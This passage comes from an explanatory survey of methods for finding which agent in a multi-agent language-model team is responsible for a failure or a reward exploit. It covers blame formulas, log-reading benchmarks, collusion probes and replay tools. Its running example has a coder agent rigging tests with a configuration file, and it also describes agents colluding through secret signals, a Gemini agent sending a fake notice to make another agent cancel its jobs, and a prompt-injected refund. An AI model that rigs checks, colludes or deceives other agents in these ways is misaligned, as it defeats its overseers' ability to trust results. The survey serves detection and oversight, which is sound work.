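car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The two figures add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, so neither car is responsible for it. Car 1 is more responsible because it was better able to stop.

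The same numbers apply to an exploit. Suppose the tester would catch the coder's file with probability 0.8 if it opened the files, and the planner would catch it with probability 0.4 if it read the coder's messages, but neither looks. If we take the coder's cheating as given, the tester's responsibility is 0.64 and the planner's is 0.24. If the coder could also have acted differently, its responsibility is about 0.51, the tester's 0.35 and the planner's 0.15. The last three figures add up to 1, apart from rounding, because an honest coder would have prevented the exploit with certainty.

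The planner's 0.15 is fair only if checking the coder's messages was part of its job. If it wasn't, an investigator should leave "check the messages" out of the planner's options, which reduces the planner's responsibility to 0 and gives the coder 0.6 and the tester 0.4. The investigator has to make this choice because the calculation uses only what agents are able to do. For the same reason, a tester can reduce its responsibility by becoming worse at testing. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and a measure of that would have to include an agent's duties.

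### What a fair division would require

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) compare formulas for dividing blame by checking which properties of a fair division each one satisfies. They divide a team's shortfall from the best result it could have achieved. They consider four formulas, including the Shapley value and one that blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone.

The Banzhaf index also averages the difference an agent makes, but it gives equal weight to every possible set of teammates rather than to every order of joining. Average participation, the paper's own proposal, takes the improvement each possible group of agents could have made by itself and divides it equally among the members that matter. An agent matters if its behaviour makes a difference to at least one group. Its blame is its average share over all the groups.

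| Property | One agent at a time | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total blame equals the shortfall | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| No group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself | No | No | No | No |
| Agents that contribute equally get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
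| An agent that never makes a difference gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on the differences an agent makes, and never falls when they grow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent never gets more blame for behaving better while the others stay the same | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

A fifth formula does meet the limit on groups by assigning as much blame as that limit allows, which in practice tends to be very little.

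The choice of formula greatly changes each agent's share of the blame, even in a small team. The following figures show how different formulas divide the gap in the example with two coders and a tester, using honest agents as the reference.

| Formula | Tester | Each coder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
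| Average participation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The total blame assigned by the Banzhaf index is larger than the gap, while average participation leaves 0.29 of the gap unassigned. All four formulas give the tester more blame than either coder, although the tester rigged nothing. This is because the tester could have prevented the exploit alone and neither coder could.

Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a similar case with two drivers. One ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident that follows. The other obeys the rules but would probably have avoided it by speeding. Dividing blame only by consequences puts more of it on the second driver. They defend focusing on consequences as practical, but regard it as a complement to judging agents by rules. An investigator of an exploit should probably do both, and record that the coders broke a rule against tampering even if a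 formula gives them small shares of the blame.

### Behaving better and getting more blame

The last property in the list of requirements matters if a designer uses blame as a penalty in training. We can use a small game from the 2021 paper to see why the Shapley value lacks it. Suppose two agents can each ignore a broken program, patch it or repair it fully. If both ignore it, the result is worth 0. If at least one repairs it and neither patches it, the result is worth 2. But a patch blocks a full repair, so if either agent patches the program, the result is worth 0.9 whatever the other does.

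Suppose both agents ignore the program. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could have removed all of it with a full repair, so they share the blame equally and get 1 each. Now suppose agent 1 patches the program while agent 2 still ignores it. The result improves from 0 to 0.9, and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer make a difference, because agent 1's patch would block its repair. Agent 1 is therefore blamed for the whole shortfall, and its blame rises from 1 to 1.1. Because agent 1 gets more blame for improving the result, an agent trained to avoid blame would learn to ignore the program.

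Any formula must produce the same figures as the Shapley value here if its total equals the shortfall, it treats equal agents equally, and it gives no blame to an agent that makes no difference. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula with these three properties can also guarantee that better behaviour never brings more blame, so a designer has to give up at least one of the four. Average participation can leave part of the shortfall unassigned. In this game, agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it patches the program, but 0.37 of the shortfall of 1.1 is then assigned to nobody. Its guarantee about better behaviour is also limited to changes that leave the same set of agents able to make a difference.

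The paper tested this property in a simulation with misspecified costs. One agent steered across a grid, partly according to a policy that treated dangerous squares as no worse than ordinary ones. A supervising agent could override its moves at a small cost, and planned its interventions using an estimate of how often the other agent would follow a sound policy. With average participation, and with the formula that considers one agent at a time, the supervisor got the least blame when its estimate was correct. With the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could get less blame by acting on a wrong estimate. A tester trained to minimise its Shapley blame might therefore learn to supervise the coder badly.

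### Blame when the evidence is incomplete

All these calculations require the investigator to know how each agent behaves. In practice, they have to estimate this from records, and an error can put blame on an innocent agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that uncertainty about the agents' behaviour must never increase any agent's blame. They modelled it on the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

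To follow it, one lists every kind of behaviour consistent with the evidence, calculates an agent's blame under each, and assigns the agent the lowest figure. Suppose one of the team's two coders wrote the only rigged file, the records don't show which coder it was, and the tester approved the file. The Shapley value gives the following possible divisions of the gap.

| Who wrote the file | Coder A | Coder B | Tester |
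|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coder B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blame under the Blackstone rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The tester's blame is 0.5 in both cases, so the tester is assigned 0.5. Each coder might be innocent, so neither gets any blame, and half of the gap remains unassigned. Averaging over the two cases would assign the whole gap by giving each coder 0.25, but one of the coders blamed would certainly be innocent.

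Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Blackstone rule with using the best estimate of each agent's behaviour. Using the estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone rule never assigned an agent too much blame, but the total it assigned fell as the uncertainty grew. Under this rule, the formula that considers one agent at a time assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small. They also tried a compromise that assumes the behaviour with the smallest shortfall consistent with the evidence. The total blame is then never too high, but an individual agent may still get too much. The Blackstone rule took much more computation, about 92 seconds compared with 2 for the best estimate in a simulation with four agents.

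Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge another problem with leaving blame unassigned. If the designer uses blame as a penalty, agents that misbehave get smaller penalties and have less reason to stop. Under this rule, agents even benefit from leaving ambiguous evidence. Two coders that write to the same folder under one account could both rig the tests and escape blame if the records were consistent with either having acted alone. An engineer who adopts the rule should therefore give each agent its own account and record which agent wrote each file.

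## Can the responsible agent be found by reading the logs?

The causal methods require knowing what each agent would have done in situations that never arose. An engineer usually starts with only a trace, the record of one episode's messages, actions and tool results. Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers have tried automated failure attribution, in which they give the trace to a language model and ask which agent and step were at fault.

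### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 teams of language-model agents to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs several specialists, and some run to 130 steps.

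The model has to find the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if episode τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same episode with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. The error at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts as the answer. Human experts read each log and judged which correction would have prevented the failure, without running the corrected episodes.

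Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of reading a log. In the all-at-once procedure, the model sees the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on that half until one step is left. The percentages below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the two kinds of team and over runs with and without the correct answer to the question.

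| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The study's figures of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step therefore come from different procedures, and the figure for the step is barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole log to compare the agents with one another, but has trouble finding a single step in a long text. They also had the model pick an agent with the all-at-once procedure and then read only that agent's steps one by one. This found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone, but used 70% more tokens.

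On the longest logs, all three procedures almost never found the right step. They were more useful for rougher questions. The all-at-once answer was within five steps of the right one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, and all three procedures correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often at fault across the whole set of logs. That could be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to retrain, but it doesn't establish who was responsible in any one episode.

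### How good are the human labels?

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed these until everyone agreed. A model's accuracy on this benchmark is therefore how often it agrees with the three experts' consensus.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that failure attribution should not aim for a single right answer. Three experts independently read 289 failed episodes and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked together. For example, one expert may expect the agents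 to search the web before writing any code, while another may accept starting with code.

In and colleagues then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and scored models on how well they reproduced the ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from Magentic-One, where random answers scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter logs, where random answers scored 0.31. They conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark and not from the models. That conclusion seems too strong. Their measure gives partial credit, so one can't compare its scores with the percentages above. Disagreement among three experts also doesn't show that all three views are reasonable, since two of them may be wrong.

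One can also check labels by rerunning the agent instead of asking for another opinion. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four language models name the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs of a single coding agent. They then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the named steps to estimate its chance of success at each point. (The next section covers such methods.) For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not fall at the named step. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step where it fell most. A human annotator labelled some of the runs too, and the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human labels the researchers tested.

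A label that fails this test can still identify a real mistake. The test compares each action with the agent's own average behaviour, as COMA's baseline does, so a mistake that the agent nearly always makes at that point causes no fall in the chance of success. But the labels were a poor guide to when to restart a run. Restarting at the point a model had labelled lowered the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, whereas restarting once the measured chance of success had fallen below that of a fresh start raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

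### Newer methods and fuller traces

Two methods from 2026 do much better on Who&When by working out how the steps depend on one another. *DCFA* has a model list every apparent deviation, draw a graph of which steps influenced which, and propose a decisive error. A second model then follows the graph from that step to its neighbours and estimates how much closer the team would have come to the right answer if each step had been correct.

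*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible. It traces backwards to find the information that fed into that step, then forwards to record where each error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and EMFA then uses a model to judge which repair would have prevented the failure, without running the team again.

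The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method found.

| Method | Model | Given the correct answer? | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | No | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | No | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| DCFA | Average of six models | Yes | 44.8 | 20.7 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 |

EMFA names the right agent in 66.7% of the logs from algorithm-built teams and 74.1% of those from Magentic-One. Methods have improved since 2025, but small differences between the newest ones mean little. On the Magentic-One logs, EMFA beats the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, which is two logs out of 58. Some of its success may also come from matching the annotators' habits. It has built-in rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out, and a rule that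 agrees with the annotators raises the score even if it doesn't identify causes any better.

Better records help too. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer using these logs could not reliably assign responsibility for at least 21% of the failures. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, one of them a single software-engineering agent with separate planning and tool-use components. Each trace includes the input to every step and background information such as the agents' instructions and the system's code. Chen and colleagues gave the traces to a model that could look up individual steps, then removed parts of the record.

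| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No background information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In the running example, the inputs would show whether the tester received the configuration file. A tester that ignored the file and one that never got it would both output "approved", but only the first could have done its job better. Letting the model re-run parts of the episode raised step accuracy a little further, to 33%.

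Early mistakes are hard to find even with full traces. When the decisive step was in the first third of a Magentic-One episode, the model found it 8% of the time, compared with 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues think this is because a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. Their annotators also found steps harder to label than agents. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

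### Two rules for the decisive step

Who&When and TraceElephant also define the correct answer differently. Suppose the planner leaves a requirement out of the plan, the coder follows the plan, the tester approves the program without noticing, and the automatic tests fail. Under the Who&When rule, the correct answer is the planner's omission, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. Under the TraceElephant rule, it is the tester's approval, because failure was inevitable after that step, as in the earlier example of the coder's file.

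A model that always named the planner in such cases would score 100% under one rule and 0% under the other. The TraceElephant rule also makes a planner's responsibility depend on which other agents are on the team. If the engineer adds a tester that approves everything, responsibility for the same bad plan moves from the planner to the tester.

When no single correction would have prevented a failure, DCFA uses a further rule and picks the step whose correction would have helped most. In one Who&When log, a team had to find the character missing from a short program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on, and an assistant made up an answer from them. DCFA assigns responsibility to the assistant, because correcting either earlier step would have only partly fixed the problem. All three rules are defensible, but an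 investigator has to choose one before they can interpret a model's answer.

### Exploits leave no visible failure

Both benchmarks contain only failures that someone had already noticed. Who&When includes only teams that failed their tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept only the 220 failures out of 380 traces. The coder's exploit was recorded as a pass, so its trace would have been excluded as a success. The accuracy figures above therefore don't show how well any of these methods would find the agent behind an exploit.

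The definition of a decisive error would also have to change. Suppose the planner again leaves out a requirement, but this time the coder can't get the program to work and rigs the tests by adding its configuration file. The tester approves the result, and a stricter check later shows that the program is useless. Under the Who&When rule, an error is decisive if correcting it would have led to success. Removing the file would not have done so, because the program would still have been broken, but a better plan might have. The decisive error is therefore the planner's under the Who&When rule and the tester's under the TraceElephant rule, and under neither is it the coder's.

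For an exploit, it makes more sense to look for a correction that would have removed the gap:

gap(τ) > 0 and gap(τ′) = 0.

Removing the file meets this condition, because the proxy reward would then have been 0, the same as the intended value. The tester's approval also meets it, and so does the planner's omission if a coder with a good plan would have written a working program. An investigator who kept only the earliest step could therefore still miss the coder. It would be safer to list every step that meets the condition and then ask which agents broke a rule.

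The model reading the trace also needs the information that the pass was false. On TraceElephant, withholding the correct answer lowered step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. For the software tasks, the "correct answer" was the result of the automatic tests, which the coder's file falsifies. A model given this result would start from the premise that nothing had gone wrong.

Could a model instead read every successful trace and pick out the exploits? Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs with 47 failed ones without telling the models which were which. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, GPT-5.5 in four, OpenAI's o3 in three, and the human annotator in one. But GPT-5.5 found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs and o3 found none in 13, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed only one.

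A successful run may contain a harmless mistake, so these reports were not necessarily wrong, but they would seriously hamper a search for exploits. If 1% of successful runs are exploits and a model flags 80% of the honest ones, an engineer has to look through about 79 false alarms for every exploit, even if the model catches every exploit. Asking the model specifically about rigged tests would presumably reduce the false alarms, though Shen and colleagues did not try this. For now, it seems better to confirm the exploit with a strict check and use the model only to look for the agents involved.

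### Fixed rules for each agent's actions

When an investigator knows what kind of cheating to look for, a simple program may work better than a language model. In the running example, the program could search the file records for any agent that created a file able to change the test report, then check whether the tester opened that file before approving it. Both checks would work even if the episode looked like a success.

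An investigator could apply rules of this kind to an experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which mainly examined whether AI agents show consideration for one another. One agent had filled a shared computing cluster's queue with jobs it needed to finish before a deadline. A newcomer could not run anything unless that agent gave up some of its places. When the first agent refused, the newcomer occasionally tried to cheat or deceive it.

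One incident shows why such rules would have to cover messages as well as commands. A newcomer running on Gemini sent the other agent a message that posed as an official notice. It announced that the simulation was over and told the agent to run a clean-up command, which would have cancelled that agent's own jobs. Agents generally saw through such messages. But if one had obeyed, the command record would have shown an agent cancelling its own jobs, which breaks no rule, and only the message would have pointed to the newcomer. (Falsified records come up again in the section on evidence.)

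The two agents in this experiment competed for the cluster rather than sharing a team reward, so the experiment does not test how to assign responsibility for a group's exploit. Fixed rules also detect only the tricks their author thought of. They can show that the tester opened the configuration file, but not that it understood what the file did.

### Looking inside the agents

Agents that cooperate on an exploit may also leave nothing suspicious in the log. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads one agent's activations and gives that agent a suspicion score. They trained the probe on simulated committee meetings in which some agents were told to collude, then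 combined all the agents' scores into one score for the group.

There are several ways to combine the scores, because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. For each possible group, one can calculate how many times more likely the scores would be if that group were colluding than if nobody were. Three agents can form four groups of two or more. Suppose the ratio is 20 for the coder and tester, 2 for the planner and coder, 1 for the planner and tester, and 9 for all three. One method uses the largest ratio, 20, and another uses the average, 8. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best on every task.

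One study tested probes on blackjack games in which some players secretly signalled to each other about the cards. For each of the four open-weight models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, meaning that a randomly chosen episode with collusion nearly always scored higher than one without. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell episodes with collusion from those without unless they had seen examples of that kind of signalling. When Claude Sonnet was instead given examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 episodes with collusion.

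These results are for agents that had been told to collude. The probes worked only partly in other researchers' environments, where collusion arose without instructions. Such cases are probably closer to an exploit that a team learns in training, and reading the log is least useful in them. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of the 229 episodes in which they colluded.

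Detecting that a group colluded is also easier than naming its members. The average of 8 in the example is a reason to suspect the team, but it doesn't identify which agents colluded. The largest ratio suggests the coder and tester, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with team size, reaching 502 for a team of nine, and several may fit the scores almost equally well. Rose and colleagues treat identifying the members as a separate goal.

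In the running example, the tester may not have colluded. If it approved the file without opening it, it had no plan to conceal, and a collusion probe would have nothing to detect. The trace would be better evidence, because it would show that the tester never opened the file. Probes also require access to the models' internals, which an engineer does not have for an agent that runs on another company's servers.

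## Can re-running the episode identify the responsible agent?

A log records only what the agents did, but the cause of an exploit depends on what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. An investigator who can restore the episode can test this with replay, which means going back to one step, changing the action, letting the agents continue from there, and checking whether the exploit happens again. Language models vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little, and the investigator has to compare how often the exploit happens over many reruns with and without the change.

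### Redrawing an action

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an open-source tool, CAR, that replays the steps of a single agent. The procedure carries over to a team whose members take turns:

1. Restore everything the acting agent could see at the chosen step, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages.
2. Keep the earlier actions as they were, and have the same model choose a new action at this step.
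3. Let the agents continue to the end, and score the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The step's effect is the fall in the rate of the bad outcome from 100%, its rate in the recorded episode, and it comes with a confidence interval.

CAR can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages, or switch to a different model from that step on.

The investigator decides what counts as a bad outcome, and this choice greatly affects the result for an exploit. Suppose again that the coder adds its configuration file half the time, the tester approves everything, and honest programs work 40% of the time. If the investigator scores "exploit confirmed", redrawing the coder's action lowers the rate from 100% to 50%. If they score "task failed" with a strict check, the rate falls only to 80%, because many honest programs fail too. If they rely on the automatic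 tests, the recorded episode counts as a success, and redrawing the coder's action lowers the pass rate from 100% to 70%, which makes the configuration file look like a valuable contribution.

### The latest step that still matters

Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. If the planner writes a new plan, the coder writes a new submission, which contains the file only half the time. Redrawing the plan therefore lowers the exploit rate to 50%, just as redrawing the coder's action does, even though the plan had nothing to do with the exploit.

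Because of this, Shah's CAR selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, rather than using the size of an effect to find the cause. That step is the last point at which choosing again could still have prevented the outcome. In this example, redrawing the tester's approval changes nothing, so the rule correctly selects the coder's step. It does less well with other habits. The percentages below show how often the exploit recurs.

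| Agents' habits | Plan redrawn | Coder's action redrawn | Approval redrawn | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder cheats half the time, tester approves everything | 50% | 50% | 100% | Coder |
| Coder cheats half the time, tester catches 20% of rigged files | 40% | 40% | 80% | Tester |
| Coder always cheats, tester catches 20% of rigged files | 80% | 80% | 80% | Tester |
| Coder always cheats, tester approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | Nobody |

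The rule selects a tester that catches a fifth of rigged files but not one that approves everything, so improving the tester can make it look responsible. The rule's choice can also depend on the number of reruns. A tester that catches 2% of rigged files would probably catch none in 20 reruns, and the rule would select the coder. In 1,000 reruns the tester would catch about 20, and the rule would select the tester instead.

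It may be better to use the same reruns to measure how much each step raised the chance of an exploit, as Shen and colleagues did for a single coding agent. In the second row of the table, the chance is 40% both before and after the plan, 80% after the coder's action and 100% after the tester's approval. The planner therefore accounts for none of the increase, the coder for 40 percentage points and the tester for 20.

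This also works when the planner is involved. Suppose half of its plans contain the hint from the previous example. The coder cheats 90% of the time when the plan contains the hint and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and the tester approves everything. In an episode where the plan contains the hint and the coder cheats, the chance of an exploit rises from 50% to 90% after the plan and to 100% after the coder's action. The planner accounts for 40 percentage points of the increase and the coder for 10, whereas Shah's rule would select only the coder, given enough reruns.

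### Steps that cause an exploit together

When an exploit needs two steps, how much each step raises the chance of a bad outcome depends on which came first. In Shah's main synthetic test, a process has three steps, and the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Shah gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, so each of these two steps must go wrong with probability q = 0.3 when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome is then 0.09 at the start, 0.3 once the first has gone wrong, and 1 once both have. The second step gets most of the increase only because it came later.

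CAR can calculate Shapley values over steps instead. It keeps some steps as recorded, redraws the rest, and averages the difference that keeping each step makes. The measures give the following results for the two steps.

| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing one step at a time | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Increase at each step | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
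| CAR's estimate of the Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.909 |

CAR's sum includes the third, irrelevant step, which it estimated at about 0. In a second synthetic test, only the middle step of three mattered, and the latest-step rule found it. Shah also demonstrates CAR on a customer-support agent that issues a refund after reading a message with hidden instructions. CAR selects the decision to refund, one step before the refund itself. Shah compared CAR's results with a known answer only in the synthetic tests. Those tests suggest that the calculations are right, but we don't know how well CAR would find the cause of a real team's exploit.

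Computing Shapley values for a real team requires combinations in which an early step changes but a later one stays as recorded, so a tester's review may again describe code that no longer exists.

An investigator can get each agent's share by adding up the shares of its steps, but the total depends on how the log divides the agent's work. Suppose the coder writes the file in one step and copies it into the submission in another, the tester approves it in a third, and the exploit needs all three. If none of these steps would go wrong when redrawn, each has a share of 1/3, so the coder gets 2/3 and the tester 1/3. If the log had recorded the coder's work as a single step, each agent would get 1/2. Keeping or redrawing all of an agent's steps together seems fairer.

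Adding up steps also leaves out agents that did nothing. A planner that read about the file and said nothing has no step to redraw, unless the log records its silence as a turn. Like the causal measures in the earlier section, the shares also don't reflect what an agent knew or what its job was.

### Correcting an action instead

A coder that always cheats will cheat again when CAR redraws its action, so its step shows no effect. COMA's formula has the same problem. Redrawing tests whether the outcome would have been different if the agent had chosen again. To find out whether an honest action would have prevented the exploit, the investigator has to supply one. Here they could delete only the configuration file from the submission, and the exploit would disappear every time.

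The two tests are most useful together. If correcting the coder's action prevents the exploit but redrawing it doesn't, the coder cheats habitually and needs retraining. If redrawing the action nearly always prevents the exploit too, the coder's behavior in this episode was unusual, and the investigator might look for something unusual in what the coder had read.

Two methods correct actions, but both start from failed tasks, not exploits. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of single agents. For each step, a language model receives the step, what came before it, the error and the correct answer, and proposes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The repair rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school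 arithmetic.

This success rate needs some caution because Bonagiri and colleagues actually ran the repaired attempts only on programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a language model judged whether the repair would have worked. When they checked 30 of these judgements on each of the two web-search benchmarks, 90.9% and 86.2% of the clear cases were right. When they left the correct answer out of the prompt, the share of corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the difficult web-search questions, but rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on programming. So on some tasks, part of the success came from knowing the answer. In a study of exploits, there is also a danger that a search for any small edit that makes the tests pass could itself produce the coder's configuration file.

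*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections to failed team episodes to produce training data. DeepSeek-R1 sees the failed episode and the correct solution, and corrects one step at a time from the beginning. The team continues from each corrected step. As in Who&When, the first step whose correction leads to success counts as the decisive error. The researchers also damage one step in successful episodes and, if the team then fails, label that step as the error. They collected more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems and used them to train a small model to find the decisive step from logs, without any replay. This model found it in 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 17% to 19%.

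CAR therefore selects the latest step that matters and AgenTracer the earliest. But a correction also gives every later agent a fresh start, which makes the earliest step a risky choice. Suppose the coder cheats half the time and an investigator makes a pointless correction to the plan. The exploit disappears in half of the reruns anyway. A procedure that tries each correction once would then blame the planner half the time. With three attempts per step, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. (This matters less for CausalFlow's programming tasks, where rerunning the same code gives the same result.)

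The remedy is to rerun the original action as often as the alternative, and count only the improvement over those reruns. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this with a single agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. In each of 30 failed episodes, Zhang chose the step where the agent had been least confident, then the best of four alternative actions at that step. This alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action did when rerun, but only 3.3 points more often than the best alternative at a randomly chosen step (interval −2.1 to 13.3). A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that its step caused the failure, because correcting a different step might also have worked.

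Correcting a well-chosen step does seem to fix more failures than luck alone would. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Restarting the task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of them in three attempts. Replaying the episode up to a suspicious step and intervening there fixed 20.2% in one attempt.

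C3, the training method described earlier, compares several messages from the same model without using corrections. A rigged submission gets a large share of the gap only if some of the coder's other drafts are honest, so C3 also can't detect a coder that always cheats. The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What replaces the recorded action | Question it answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
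| CAR | A new action from the same model | Would choosing again have changed the outcome? | Recovered the planted causes in synthetic tests |
| C3 | Several messages from the same model | Which of the messages this agent might write does best? | Trained a two-agent team to 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a shared score |
| CausalFlow | A small repair by a model that knows the answer | Could some repair at this step have saved the attempt? | Repaired 42.7% of failures |
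| AgenTracer | A correction by a model that knows the answer | What is the earliest step whose correction saves the attempt? | Labelled over 2,000 failures |

### How many reruns are enough?

If an exploit recurs about half the time, 16 reruns measure the rate with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and 100 reruns reduce the error to 5 points. Zhang's experiment shows how much results from 16 reruns can vary. It used 27,520 reruns to measure the effects of 172 steps, with two independent sets of 16 reruns for each action. The effects in the two sets had a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between their rankings of all 172 steps was only 0.33. Rankings within a single episode, which matter more to an investigator, agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60 in the episodes where Zhang could calculate one. In one set, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different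 from zero. An exploit that depends on a single file should have a much larger effect than most of these steps, so it should take fewer reruns to detect.

Reruns are less reliable in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues tested C3's consistency by splitting its reruns in half and comparing how each half ranked the first agent's alternative messages. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the result of the ten-agent chain. When a long chain exploits a reward, a harmless planner early in the chain could therefore appear to have a good or bad influence purely by chance.

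Computation also grows with the length of the episode. Testing all 130 steps of a long Magentic-One log with 100 reruns each would take 13,000 partial episodes, and Shapley values would take many more. An investigator could avoid most of this by reading the log first and replaying only the steps where an agent created or approved a suspicious file. Bonagiri and colleagues spent only about $130 on model calls for their whole study, but they tried three corrections per step and predicted many of the outcomes.

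### Restoring the models, the files and the outside world

A replay is useful only to the extent that it restores the original state. Models that run on a provider's servers often don't reproduce their own outputs, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. When Luan and colleagues reran whole tasks at temperature 0, the same failure recurred in 68.0% of reruns. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point raised this to 80.8%, but even then only 52.4% of the failures recurred in all three reruns.

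Restoring the text may not be enough either. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) compared sending a transcript back to a model as a new prompt with resuming the model's saved internal state, at points where the model was almost undecided between two tokens. Two exact resumptions disagreed on 9% to 23% of the credit estimates, and resending the transcript raised the share that changed by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. These estimates came from single samples. Chen and colleagues describe the disturbance as close to zero on average, so averaging many reruns should remove most of it. Shah found that a model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, reproduced its outputs exactly.

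Leftover files can distort a re-run more than rounding errors do. If the investigator restores the coder's messages but not its folder, the configuration file from the original episode is still there. The coder may now write an honest program, but the testing tool loads the old file and reports a pass. The coder's step would then appear to have little or no effect on the result, and the investigator might clear the agent that rigged the tests. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by saving and restoring the agent's context and working environment together.

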